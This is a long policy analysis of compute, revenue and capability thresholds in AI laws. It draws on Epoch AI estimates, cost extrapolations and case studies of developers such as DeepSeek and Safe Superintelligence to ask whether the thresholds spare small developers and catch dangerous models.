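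The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for the existing compute figures and wants Congress to adopt a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write the definition, consult companies and update it regularly. Such a definition could exempt a harmless model that used a lot of compute and cover a dangerous one that used little. But the agency would have the hardest work, which is to choose the tests, set the passing scores and decide which of the many new models to test.

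### The cost of finding out who is covered

If a law covers every model that passes a capability test, even developers of harmless models need some evidence that theirs fail. If, for example, a proper set of tests cost $500,000, a developer who spent $260,000 on a training run would spend nearly twice as much on testing. A capability threshold with no filter on who must test could therefore be expensive for small developers, even if it never covered any of them.

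Cheaper tests are possible, but a model's score depends on how hard the evaluator tries. A model may fail a task on its first attempt and succeed with more time, better instructions, software tools or some extra training. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5 percent of independent attempts, it has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in fifty. A criminal who can see whether an attack has worked may try fifty times, so an evaluator who tries once could badly underestimate the danger.

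A developer that runs its own tests has a reason to stop testing early, since a low score exempts it from the law. Legislators could require a minimum number of attempts and a standard set of tools, but fifty attempts cost about fifty times as much as one. An outside evaluator has less reason to want a low score, but still needs time, money and good access to the model.

Benchmarks also saturate as models improve, meaning that most good models score close to 100 percent and the test no longer distinguishes between them. A law with a fixed passing score of 80 percent would then cover nearly every new model. Regulators applying the EU's relative definition couldn't tell from the test whether a model matches the best one, because a much weaker model might score 97 percent when the best scores 98. They would then need harder tests, and each new test can change which developers are covered.

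A capability threshold can also cover a cheap model. A three-person company might spend a few thousand dollars training a free open model on hacking exercises and produce a dangerous model, yet a yearly outside audit might bankrupt the company. One answer is to give such a company only the duties that reduce the danger, such as limiting who can use the model, and to require long reports and audits only from companies with more money.

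### Compute first, tests second

Supporters of compute thresholds reply that regulators can use compute to decide which developers must test their models, then use the test results to decide which developers have further duties, as Heim and Koessler propose. Developers of small models would then not have to pay for testing.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, 2025), another study for the Commission's research service, suggests using a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for a regulator to test thoroughly. The threshold would have to rise as more developers passed it.

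A hypothetical example shows what the combination gains and loses. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which 40 exceed the compute threshold. Twelve models are dangerous, eight above the threshold and four below it. Testing costs $500,000 per model, detects three-quarters of the dangerous models it is used on and never flags a safe one.

| Rule | Models tested | Cost of testing | Dangerous models covered | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
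|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold alone | 0 | $0 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Tests for every model | 1,000 | $500 million | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Compute threshold, then tests | 40 | $20 million | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The combination costs a twenty-fifth as much as testing every model, and it exempts the 32 harmless models that a compute threshold alone would cover. But it misses a larger number of dangerous models than either of the other two rules. It covers a model only if the model exceeds the compute threshold and tests reveal dangerous abilities, so it misses the four that used too little compute and the two whose abilities the tests failed to reveal.

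The EU also combines compute and tests, but a model above 10^25 FLOP has the full duties unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal. When test results are unclear, the model stays covered, whereas the two-step rule would exempt it. The EU approach would therefore tend to miss fewer dangerous models above the threshold, but it would burden developers of harmless models more.

Neither approach can rely on one round of tests. As the EU acknowledges in its recital, a model's full abilities may become clearer only after its release, when customers connect it to new tools or find new uses for it. Lawmakers would need to require new tests after major changes. A model also needs protection against theft during training, before the finished version can be tested.

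A weak model with a hundred million users would also escape both steps if it took little compute to train and showed no catastrophic abilities in tests. To cover it, a law would need a separate user threshold, with duties suited to the harms of wide use. In the EU, the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold, but it has to learn about the model first, and the developer has no duty to notify it. If the Commission learns of the model only after a small team has published the weights, designation can't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

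## Whether a fixed compute line keeps sparing small developers

A compute threshold spares small developers the cost of testing only while their models stay below it. They can easily stay below 10^26 operations today, because a training run of that size costs about $260 million. But the American laws fix the number of operations, and the price of an operation keeps falling, so a run of that size is getting cheaper.

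*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that a threshold of 10^26 causes problems whether lawmakers keep it or raise it. If they keep it, cheaper computing would eventually bring much of the AI industry above it. If they raise it to keep up with the leading models, it would cover only the largest companies, while smaller developers reach the same capabilities with too little compute to be covered. Ball later proposed research spending as the better measure.

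In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball gives the example of GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. Within 18 months, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens also takes far fewer operations, about 7 × 10^23, or a thirtieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 149.7 on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than nine months earlier, in August 2025, scores 150.0. The estimates of training compute are 9.7 × 10^24 operations for V4 Pro and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 estimate is speculative. If both estimates are right, V4 Pro matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of the compute and stayed just under the EU's threshold.

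In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had been falling five- to tenfold a year. That is the price of running models, not training them, so the finding is only indirect evidence for Ball's argument.

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly reply that regulators can raise the number. Erben and colleagues, for example, recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They accept that capabilities will spread to models trained with less compute. They would deal with those models mainly by other means, and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

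This reply works if the threshold is meant to help regulators learn what the newest models can do, but not if it is meant to cover every model above some level of danger. Ball's dilemma therefore combines worries about small developers and about dangerous models, and only the worry about small developers depends on the price of computing.

### When small developers could afford a covered model

If the price of an operation halves every T years, a training run that costs C today will cost this much after t years:

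cost after t years = C × 2^(−t/T)

The time until the cost falls to a given sum is therefore:

t = T × log₂(C ÷ sum)

Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar rose by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. That gives a doubling time, T, of about 1.7 years, with a 90 percent interval of 1.4 to 2.3. At the mid-range price used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs $26 million at the end of 2026. At that rate of improvement, the cost falls to $10 million about 2.3 years later (1.7 × log₂(2.6)).

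| Training compute | Cost, end of 2026 | Falls below $10 million | Falls below $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $26 million | Spring 2029 (late 2028 to early 2030) | End of 2034 (mid-2033 to late 2037) |
| 10^26 | $260 million | End of 2034 (mid-2033 to late 2037) | Mid-2040 (early 2038 to mid-2045) |

The dates in brackets use the two ends of the interval for T. They leave out uncertainty about today's cost, but doubling or halving that cost would move every date by only 1.7 years. The same budget buys ten times as much compute after 5.6 years, so a developer that can just afford a run at the European threshold will have to wait until the 2030s to afford one at the American threshold.

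Extrapolating to 2040 from three years of data is risky, especially since the gains were uneven. Performance per dollar rose by 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In 2025 Epoch AI itself projected slower improvement, about 30 percent a year, for the hardware used in the largest training runs. At that rate the price of compute halves every 2.6 years, and a run of 10^25 operations would first cost less than $10 million in the summer of 2030.

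Small developers may also pay more than the estimated average. The estimate uses purchase prices, but most small developers rent. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e gives nearly six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, but a startup renting the TPU also pays Google's margin. The H100's performance per dollar rose only about 25 percent between early 2023 and late 2025. Nearly all the overall improvement came from newer chips, which a small developer may have to wait for.

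The 49 percent estimate, however, leaves out the gain from switching to 8-bit training. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. The American laws count operations regardless of precision, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training gets more countable operations for its money. If the switch cuts the price per operation by a third, as Denain and Wu's figures suggest, every date in the table moves about a year earlier.

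A developer must also pay for experiments. If a developer with $10 million for all its computing divided that budget as the three companies in Denain and Wu's study did, it could spend only $1 million to $2.3 million on the final run. That amount would become enough to buy 10^25 operations between late 2032 and early 2035.

Ball is right that a fixed threshold will cover smaller developers over time, but the change is slow. A threshold of 10^26 operations should keep exempting developers with $10 million to spend on a final training run until about the mid-2030s. The European threshold will stop exempting them around 2029.

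### More models, but not many more developers

Forecasts show the number of covered models growing much faster than this arithmetic suggests. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. A model counts as notable if it is highly cited, widely used, expensive, historically important or the best of its time at something.

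To produce the forecast, Epoch AI first projects the size of the largest training run each year from three quantities: the money invested in the computing cluster, the performance a dollar buys, and the length of the run. It then assumes that the year's other models are distributed below that maximum as they were from 2010 to 2024, and counts how many exceed each threshold. In the median scenario, the largest cluster costs $200 billion in 2030. A conservative scenario, in which investment levels off at $30 billion, gives 61 models above 10^26 by 2030, and an aggressive one, with a trillion-dollar cluster, gives 528.

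According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold. Chips have also become cheaper, with the compute a dollar buys growing 49 percent a year, but this explains only about a quarter of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from leading companies spending more. If training compute and compute per dollar kept growing at these rates for three years, the largest runs would use 125 times as much compute, but the cost of reaching a fixed threshold would fall by only about 70 percent.

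Leading models outgrow a fixed compute threshold long before training a model at that threshold becomes cheap. Most of the additional models that cross it can come from the same rich companies, which release several a year.

The models counted so far fit this explanation. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 entries from only 12 developers. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five, which together make up more than half the list. The other nine developers are Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, xAI and Z.ai. Mistral, Inflection and Z.ai are the closest to small firms, but Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in the year that Denain and Wu examined.

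Later estimates put at least one more developer above the threshold, Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. A developer can also move back below it. Epoch AI had put Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus well above 10^25, but it puts the company's newer GLM-4.7, from December 2025, at 4.4 × 10^24. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24. These companies have improved their results without larger training runs, either by choice or because they were short of chips.

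Epoch AI's list could miss some small developers, because Epoch AI looked for models from companies known to have many chips and for models with high benchmark scores. Both searches might miss a small developer that used its compute inefficiently and got a mediocre model from more than 10^25 operations, which would be a clear case of over-inclusion. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 operations but could not confidently rule out.

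The forecast is hard to check above 10^26. Epoch AI has published estimates above that level for three models, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. That is well short of the 10 it expected by the start of 2026, but it has no compute figure for most American models released since then. The true number in late 2026 could be close to either the conservative forecast of 10 or the median forecast of 30.

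There is reason to think that a fixed compute line lags behind. Transformer notes that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. That result gives companies less reason to attempt a huge training run.

Forecasts for the EU's threshold are even less certain. Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their figures range from 25 to 2,007. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. That would strain the Commission's capacity to examine them, but none of them might come from small developers.

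Epoch AI lists forecasting the number of developers as a priority for future work. Such a forecast would be more informative about small developers than any count of models, and it would have to account for the fact that a single company often trains many models.

### The quarrel over Anthropic's draft

Ball's objection came up again in Washington in October 2026, when a draft federal bill attributed to Anthropic began to circulate with a threshold of 10^25. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

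Sacks repeated the criticism on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he complained that leading models now take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Smaller firms would then have to meet rules designed for much more advanced systems, and richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily.

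The figure of 10^27 is plausible, since it is only twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. At the speed per chip used earlier to price training runs, it could perform 10^27 operations in 19 days. By contrast, 10^25 is badly out of date as a description of the frontier in late 2026. It is less than half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

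Cheaper computing would not necessarily bring most startups under the rules. Under Anthropic's published framework of June 2026, falling prices alone cannot bring in a small developer, because the framework covers only developers that also have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. A startup that trains one model at the compute threshold pays about $26 million for the final run. Even if its total computing bill is ten times as large, it spends only about a quarter of the $1 billion, and that share will shrink for the same model as computing gets cheaper.

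Sacks has a better case against the October draft. As Rijo describes it, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^25, and revenue matters only for the upper of two tiers. A startup could therefore enter the lower tier through compute alone. But Rijo refers to "the biggest AI labs" when summarizing the main duties, which include publishing safety plans and paying outside experts to check models. The burden on a startup would depend on what the final version requires of the lower tier.

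Most AI startups build products on other companies' models and never attempt a large training run, so "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration even for that tier, at least for the next few years. At the rate in the table, a run of 10^25 operations will still cost more than $1 million in 2034.

Fine-tuning could bring startups into the lower tier much sooner, because the draft adds the operations used in fine-tuning to those of the original training run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. If a company that fine-tunes it counts as having "trained" a frontier model, Sacks would be right almost immediately. Startups therefore have more to gain from a clear sentence about fine-tuning than from a higher compute threshold.

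### How to move the threshold

How often lawmakers need to change a compute threshold depends on what they want it to track. The next table starts with 10^26 at the end of 2026 and extends the trends above for four years. For capability, it uses Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency improves 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

| What the threshold should hold steady | Change needed each year | Threshold at the end of 2030 |
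|---|---|---|
| The cost of a run at the threshold | Up about 1.5-fold | 5 × 10^26 |
| The distance from the largest training runs | Up fivefold | 6 × 10^28 |
| The capability of a model at the threshold | Down 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold | Between 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^23 |

These figures illustrate Ball's dilemma. No single threshold can do all three, because the first two require raising it and the last requires lowering it. But to keep sparing small developers, a legislature would need to raise the threshold tenfold only about every six years, compared with every 17 months to follow the leading models.

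California's procedure, a yearly review followed by a new statute, is slow but probably fast enough to keep sparing small developers. If the Department of Technology recommended a higher threshold by January 2027 and legislators agreed that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. In the meantime, the cost of a training run at the current threshold would fall by about a third, to roughly $175 million, which is still far more than a small developer could afford, while the compute used to train the leading models would grow fivefold.

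The European Commission can amend the threshold without a new statute, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the AI Act mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to change the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Two months earlier, in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, Bertuzzi (2026) had reported that an internal document gave low priority to rules on the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. Those criteria would matter more if the Commission raised the threshold, because it would then need to designate dangerous models that fell below it.

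The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the compute figure but not lower it, so it addresses only the part of Ball's dilemma that concerns small developers. An official who raised the figure too far could not correct the mistake, which may make officials reluctant to raise it at all.

Erben and colleagues also compare fixed reviews, perhaps twice a year, with continuous assessment by an expert body. Fixed reviews let developers plan, but a developer might time a training run to finish before the next review. Continuous assessment responds faster and lets the regulator build technical knowledge, but it needs more staff and leaves companies less certain of their duties. Erben and colleagues lean toward continuous assessment, and suggest that regulators reduce the uncertainty by publishing the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall. A large training run can take two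 to six months, and a developer should not find halfway through that the rules have changed.

#### A threshold relative to the largest model

A relative threshold would avoid most of this work. The law could cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run to date, so the threshold would rise automatically. If the largest run is now 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, and a run of 10^28 would raise it to 10^27.

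A threshold set relative to the largest training run would cover far fewer models than a fixed one. In Epoch AI's median scenario, developers release 11 notable models in 2030 that come within a factor of ten of the largest run, compared with a total of 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by then. The figure of 11 falls to 3 in the conservative scenario and rises to 56 in the aggressive one, but a well-staffed regulator could manage even 56.

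Erben and colleagues see several problems with a relative threshold. A developer planning a model could not be sure whether the law would cover it, since that would depend on what rivals trained in the meantime. A leading company could also announce an enormous training run, or keep one secret, to influence who else was covered. And the threshold would not adjust for efficiency gains, so it would exempt capable models faster than any other method. They suggest basing the threshold on the overall trend in leading models' compute instead of the single largest run, which would make it harder for one company to manipulate.

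The rule would also need information that regulators often lack. Most American models released in 2026 have no published compute figure, and a company might not disclose a model it uses only internally. Developers would have to report their largest training runs to the regulator before anyone could calculate the threshold.

A relative threshold does not guarantee that small developers stay exempt either, though it protects them as long as the leading companies keep increasing their spending. If those companies stopped at 10^27 because larger runs were no longer worth the money, the threshold would stay at 10^26 while chips kept getting cheaper, and the dates in the earlier table would apply again. A condition in dollars, like the one in SB 1047, does not have this weakness. At Epoch AI's rate, a $100 million condition would begin to exempt runs of 10^26 operations in the spring of 2029.

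### Evidence that would decide the matter

The European Commission is best placed to find out whether small developers are crossing the threshold, because developers must notify it when a model passes 10^25 operations. It could publish the number of separate developers each year, with their revenue, staff and research spending in broad bands, without revealing anything about particular models. California's Department of Technology could collect the same information for its annual review. The count of developers would show whether a rise from 30 models to 200 came with only a few more developers, say from 12 to 15, or with many more, say from 12 to 100.

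Regulators would also need to know what small developers pay. Epoch AI's figures measure what the average dollar spent on chips buys, and most of those dollars come from very large companies. A yearly survey of rental prices and of the speeds that small teams achieve would give a better value for T. If small developers got only 20 percent more computing per dollar each year, their price per operation would halve every 3.8 years, and a run of 10^26 operations would cost them more than $10 million until the mid-2040s.

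If the trend holds, developers with about $10 million a year for all their computing should begin to pass 10^25 operations between late 2032 and early 2035. The notifications could be used to test this prediction. If several of these developers pass that level before 2030 with models they trained from scratch, computing is reaching small developers faster than the chip data suggest, and the case for a dollar condition or a company-level test becomes urgent. If those that pass early are mostly companies that fine-tuned someone else's model, lawmakers should change the counting rule instead, because a higher threshold would not help a company whose starting model already exceeded it.

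## Which well-resourced or capable developers each rule misses

A threshold that spares small developers can still miss developers that lawmakers wanted to cover, because money, compute, revenue and capability do not always rise together. DeepSeek has built strong models with little compute. Safe Superintelligence, an American laboratory, has raised billions of dollars without bringing a product to market.

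### Seven developers and five rules

The table below applies five rules to seven developers, as of December 2026. It does not account for whether a law applies to foreign companies or makes allowances for open models. The last rule comes from Anthropic's framework, and a developer can meet its threshold with either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Cells are marked "unknown" where there is no reliable figure for 2026.

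Anthropic is the easiest case. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4, from 2025, took 1.5 × 10^26 operations. That estimate is speculative, but Anthropic spends the cost of such a run every few days, so it has almost certainly done one since.

The French company Mistral passed 10^25 operations of training compute in 2024 with Mistral Large 2, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25. The Chinese company Moonshot stayed below that level with Kimi K2.5. It released a stronger model in July 2026, but that model's training compute is unknown. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and had no product.

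Duolingo is the example of a company that builds on other developers' models. Its language-learning app has used OpenAI's GPT-4 for some features since 2023, and its revenue was $748 million in 2024. The university group is from ETH Zurich and EPFL in Switzerland, which released the Apertus model in 2025. They trained its larger version, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens using a public supercomputer. By the formula given earlier, this training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

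| Developer (largest run with an estimate) | 10^25 alone | 10^26 alone | $500 million revenue alone | 10^26 and $500 million revenue | 10^25, and revenue or research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (1.5 × 10^26) | Covered | Probably covered | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| DeepSeek (9.7 × 10^24) | Too close to call | Probably missed | Unknown | Probably missed | Unknown |
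| Moonshot (5.8 × 10^24, before its July model) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral (2.1 × 10^25) | Covered | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safe Superintelligence (none) | Unknown | Unknown | Probably missed | Probably missed | Unknown |
| Duolingo (none) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| ETH Zurich and EPFL (6.3 × 10^24) | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on the definition of revenue | Not covered | Not covered |

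Fourteen of the 35 cells are unknown, but the developers know their own figures. The gaps therefore hamper outside critics more than they would hamper a regulator with the power to request those figures.

Revenue alone is the worst test. It covers Duolingo, which has no known model near the compute thresholds, and probably misses Safe Superintelligence. Whether it covers the two universities depends on whether public funding counts as revenue, because each has a budget above $500 million but gets most of it from public funds. Adding the 10^26 compute condition, as the American states do for their heavier duties, excludes Duolingo but doesn't bring in Safe Superintelligence, even though a training run of that size would cost less than a tenth of what the company had raised.

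Even a spending test might miss that laboratory. If the laboratory spread $3 billion evenly over four years, it would spend $750 million a year, below the $1 billion threshold in Anthropic's framework. It would meet the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold, which is measured over three years, but not the Act's revenue threshold.

Revenue also understates the resources of laboratories that do have customers. Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and MiniMax both lost more than $10 for every dollar they earned, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). Such a company has costs of more than $11 for each dollar of revenue, so its costs would reach $5.5 billion a year before its revenue reached $500 million. Reported losses can include non-cash items, so actual spending may be lower. But investors clearly weren't judging either company by its sales, since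 the stock market valued Z.ai at $95 billion and MiniMax at $17.7 billion in June 2026, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026).

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gave a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The number is plausible. V3 activates 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To do that in the reported chip-hours, each chip had to run at about a third of its 16-bit peak speed, near the top of Denain and Wu's range. In September 2025, DeepSeek said the reinforcement learning that turned V3's base model into R1, its reasoning model, cost only $294,000.

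The V3 figure covers the final training run and, as DeepSeek's own report states, leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out wages and, as Casper and colleagues pointed out, the training of V3's teacher model. If DeepSeek divided its research computing in the same proportions as the three companies in Denain and Wu's study, the total for V3 was between $25 million and $58 million, or four to ten times the published figure.

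DeepSeek became the standard counterexample because several rules would miss it. Training V3 took a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of that set by the American one. A $100 million condition would have missed it whether regulators counted only the final run or, by that rough estimate, all the computing behind it. The company also looked small. *No Business Model*, a newsletter essay from before DeepSeek's first fundraising, explains that the company earned some revenue by selling access to its models, kept cutting its prices and had no outside investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had looked for venture capital in 2023 and found none. He funded the research with earnings from High-Flyer, his quantitative trading fund.

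A company-size test might not have missed DeepSeek, because the American state laws count affiliates. If Liang controls both DeepSeek and the trading fund High-Flyer, the fund's revenue counts toward DeepSeek's. It's unknown whether their combined revenue exceeds $500 million. Either way, a developer backed by a trading fund could afford lawyers even if its own sales were small.

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026. It raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to Li's *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (2026). Jiang reports that about 20 billion yuan of that was Liang's own money and puts the company's value at about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion). TechNews' *DeepSeek 首輪外部集資估值逾 3,500 億人民幣* (2026) gives a lower value of about 351 billion yuan, calculated from a listed Chinese company's filing.

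DeepSeek's new funding would pay for about 28 training runs of 10^26 operations at the mid-range price. If the company stays below 10^26 operations, a shortage of chips or a preference for efficient training is a likelier reason than a lack of money. Liang told investors that the company was interested only in making its models more intelligent, so presumably much of the funding will go to research.

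Once that spending passes $1 billion a year, Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover DeepSeek regardless of how much compute its models used. Anthropic's framework would cover it only if it had also trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The estimate in the table puts DeepSeek's April 2026 model, V4 Pro, about 3 percent below that threshold. No outside estimate is that precise, and if this one leaves out reinforcement learning, V4 Pro may already have passed the threshold.

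### Hooker's critique

DeepSeek's results seemed to confirm an argument that Sara Hooker had made in an essay published five months before V3. At the time, she led the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian language-model developer that competes with larger laboratories. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which summarises the essay for policymakers, argues that a compute threshold depends on two doubtful links, from compute to capability and from capability to risk. Doctors can use a birth-weight threshold because they know how low weight relates to harm, but Cohere argues that nobody has shown such a direct relationship for training compute.

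The argument is stronger than some of the evidence given for it. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images, and a year later other researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. But a graphics chip performs far more operations a second than a processor core, so the comparison doesn't show that the task took fewer operations.

Cohere also listed small models that outperformed much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B against Falcon 180B. Parameter counts can mislead here, because a small model trained on a lot of text may use more compute than a large one trained on little. Falcon 180B trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, five times as many as Llama 3 8B, so that example supports Hooker. BLOOM, another of the large models, had 176 billion parameters but trained on only about 366 billion tokens. It used roughly half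 as much compute as Llama 3 8B, so we learn little about thresholds from its losing to a small model.

Cohere also claimed that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds of the time. That was right for the threshold of 10^26 operations, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had already passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 in 2023. Cohere's recommendations have held up better. It called for thresholds that change over time, other measures alongside compute, and clear rules for counting operations.

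### How capability grows without more training compute

The same number of operations yields more capability each year because researchers find better model designs, cleaner data and more efficient training methods. Epoch AI estimates the gain at 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, gives a much higher estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. A weighted average of the lines' slopes gives a fall in required compute of 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 57-fold.

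The next table shows how long it would take, at each rate, for a capability that first needed 10^26 operations to need only 10^25.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (Epoch AI, low) | 3.9 years |
| 5.3-fold (Epoch AI, high) | 17 months |
| 16-fold (MIRI, low) | 10 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI, high) | 7 months |

MIRI's estimate describes how fast the most efficient followers catch up, and it relies on benchmark scores, which a developer can raise by training on similar tasks. In one recent case, V4 Pro matched GPT-5 nine months later with about a seventh of the compute. That implies the compute needed falls roughly 13-fold a year, close to the low end of MIRI's estimate, though GPT-5 may not have been the most efficient model at the time. If the true rate for followers is anywhere near this, a compute threshold will stop identifying dangerous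 models much sooner than it stops exempting small developers.

An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2, shows that an efficient developer can use much less compute than is typical for a model's capability. When a company publishes no training details, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores, and it has tested this method on models whose compute it knows. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave an estimate of 4.6 × 10^24 operations, but training had taken only 1.0 × 10^24.

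Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, explains part of the followers' speed. Those answers are usually more useful for training than ordinary text, so the model needs fewer operations to reach a given level. Because distillation requires a stronger model, it helps developers catch up more than it helps them take the lead.

Post-training also matters more than it used to, because reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability to a model whose first training run was ordinary. A law that includes post-training, as California's does, counts these operations but doesn't measure how much more capability they add than the same number spent on text prediction. Outsiders also no longer know the total. Epoch AI says it can't infer the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores, because those models also use extra compute when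 they answer.

The compute a model uses to answer does not count as training compute. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 2 × 10^16. About 500 million of the longer answers would use as much compute as a training run of 10^25 operations. Whoever runs the model pays for this compute. The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, according to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

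Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up at about the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute for answering. The two changes in method came within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on work under such tight limits.

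### OpenAI's pretraining record

The best recent evidence on pretraining, the first stage of training, comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports how well the company's successive models predict text they have not seen. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when it predicts the next token, so lower is better.

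OpenAI tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year and then by about 14 percent.

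The slow years support Hooker's side. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differ little on this measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

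The improvement after February is harder to interpret because METR's chart plots perplexity against release dates and doesn't show how many operations each model took. If better algorithms caused most of the improvement, the capability achievable with a given amount of compute is rising faster than before. If larger training runs caused it, a compute threshold would have picked up the change. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests that both contributed. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research together, and then quickly enlarged its runs with computing capacity it already had. gw treats this as the explanation that alternatives must improve on, but doesn't claim to know that it's true.

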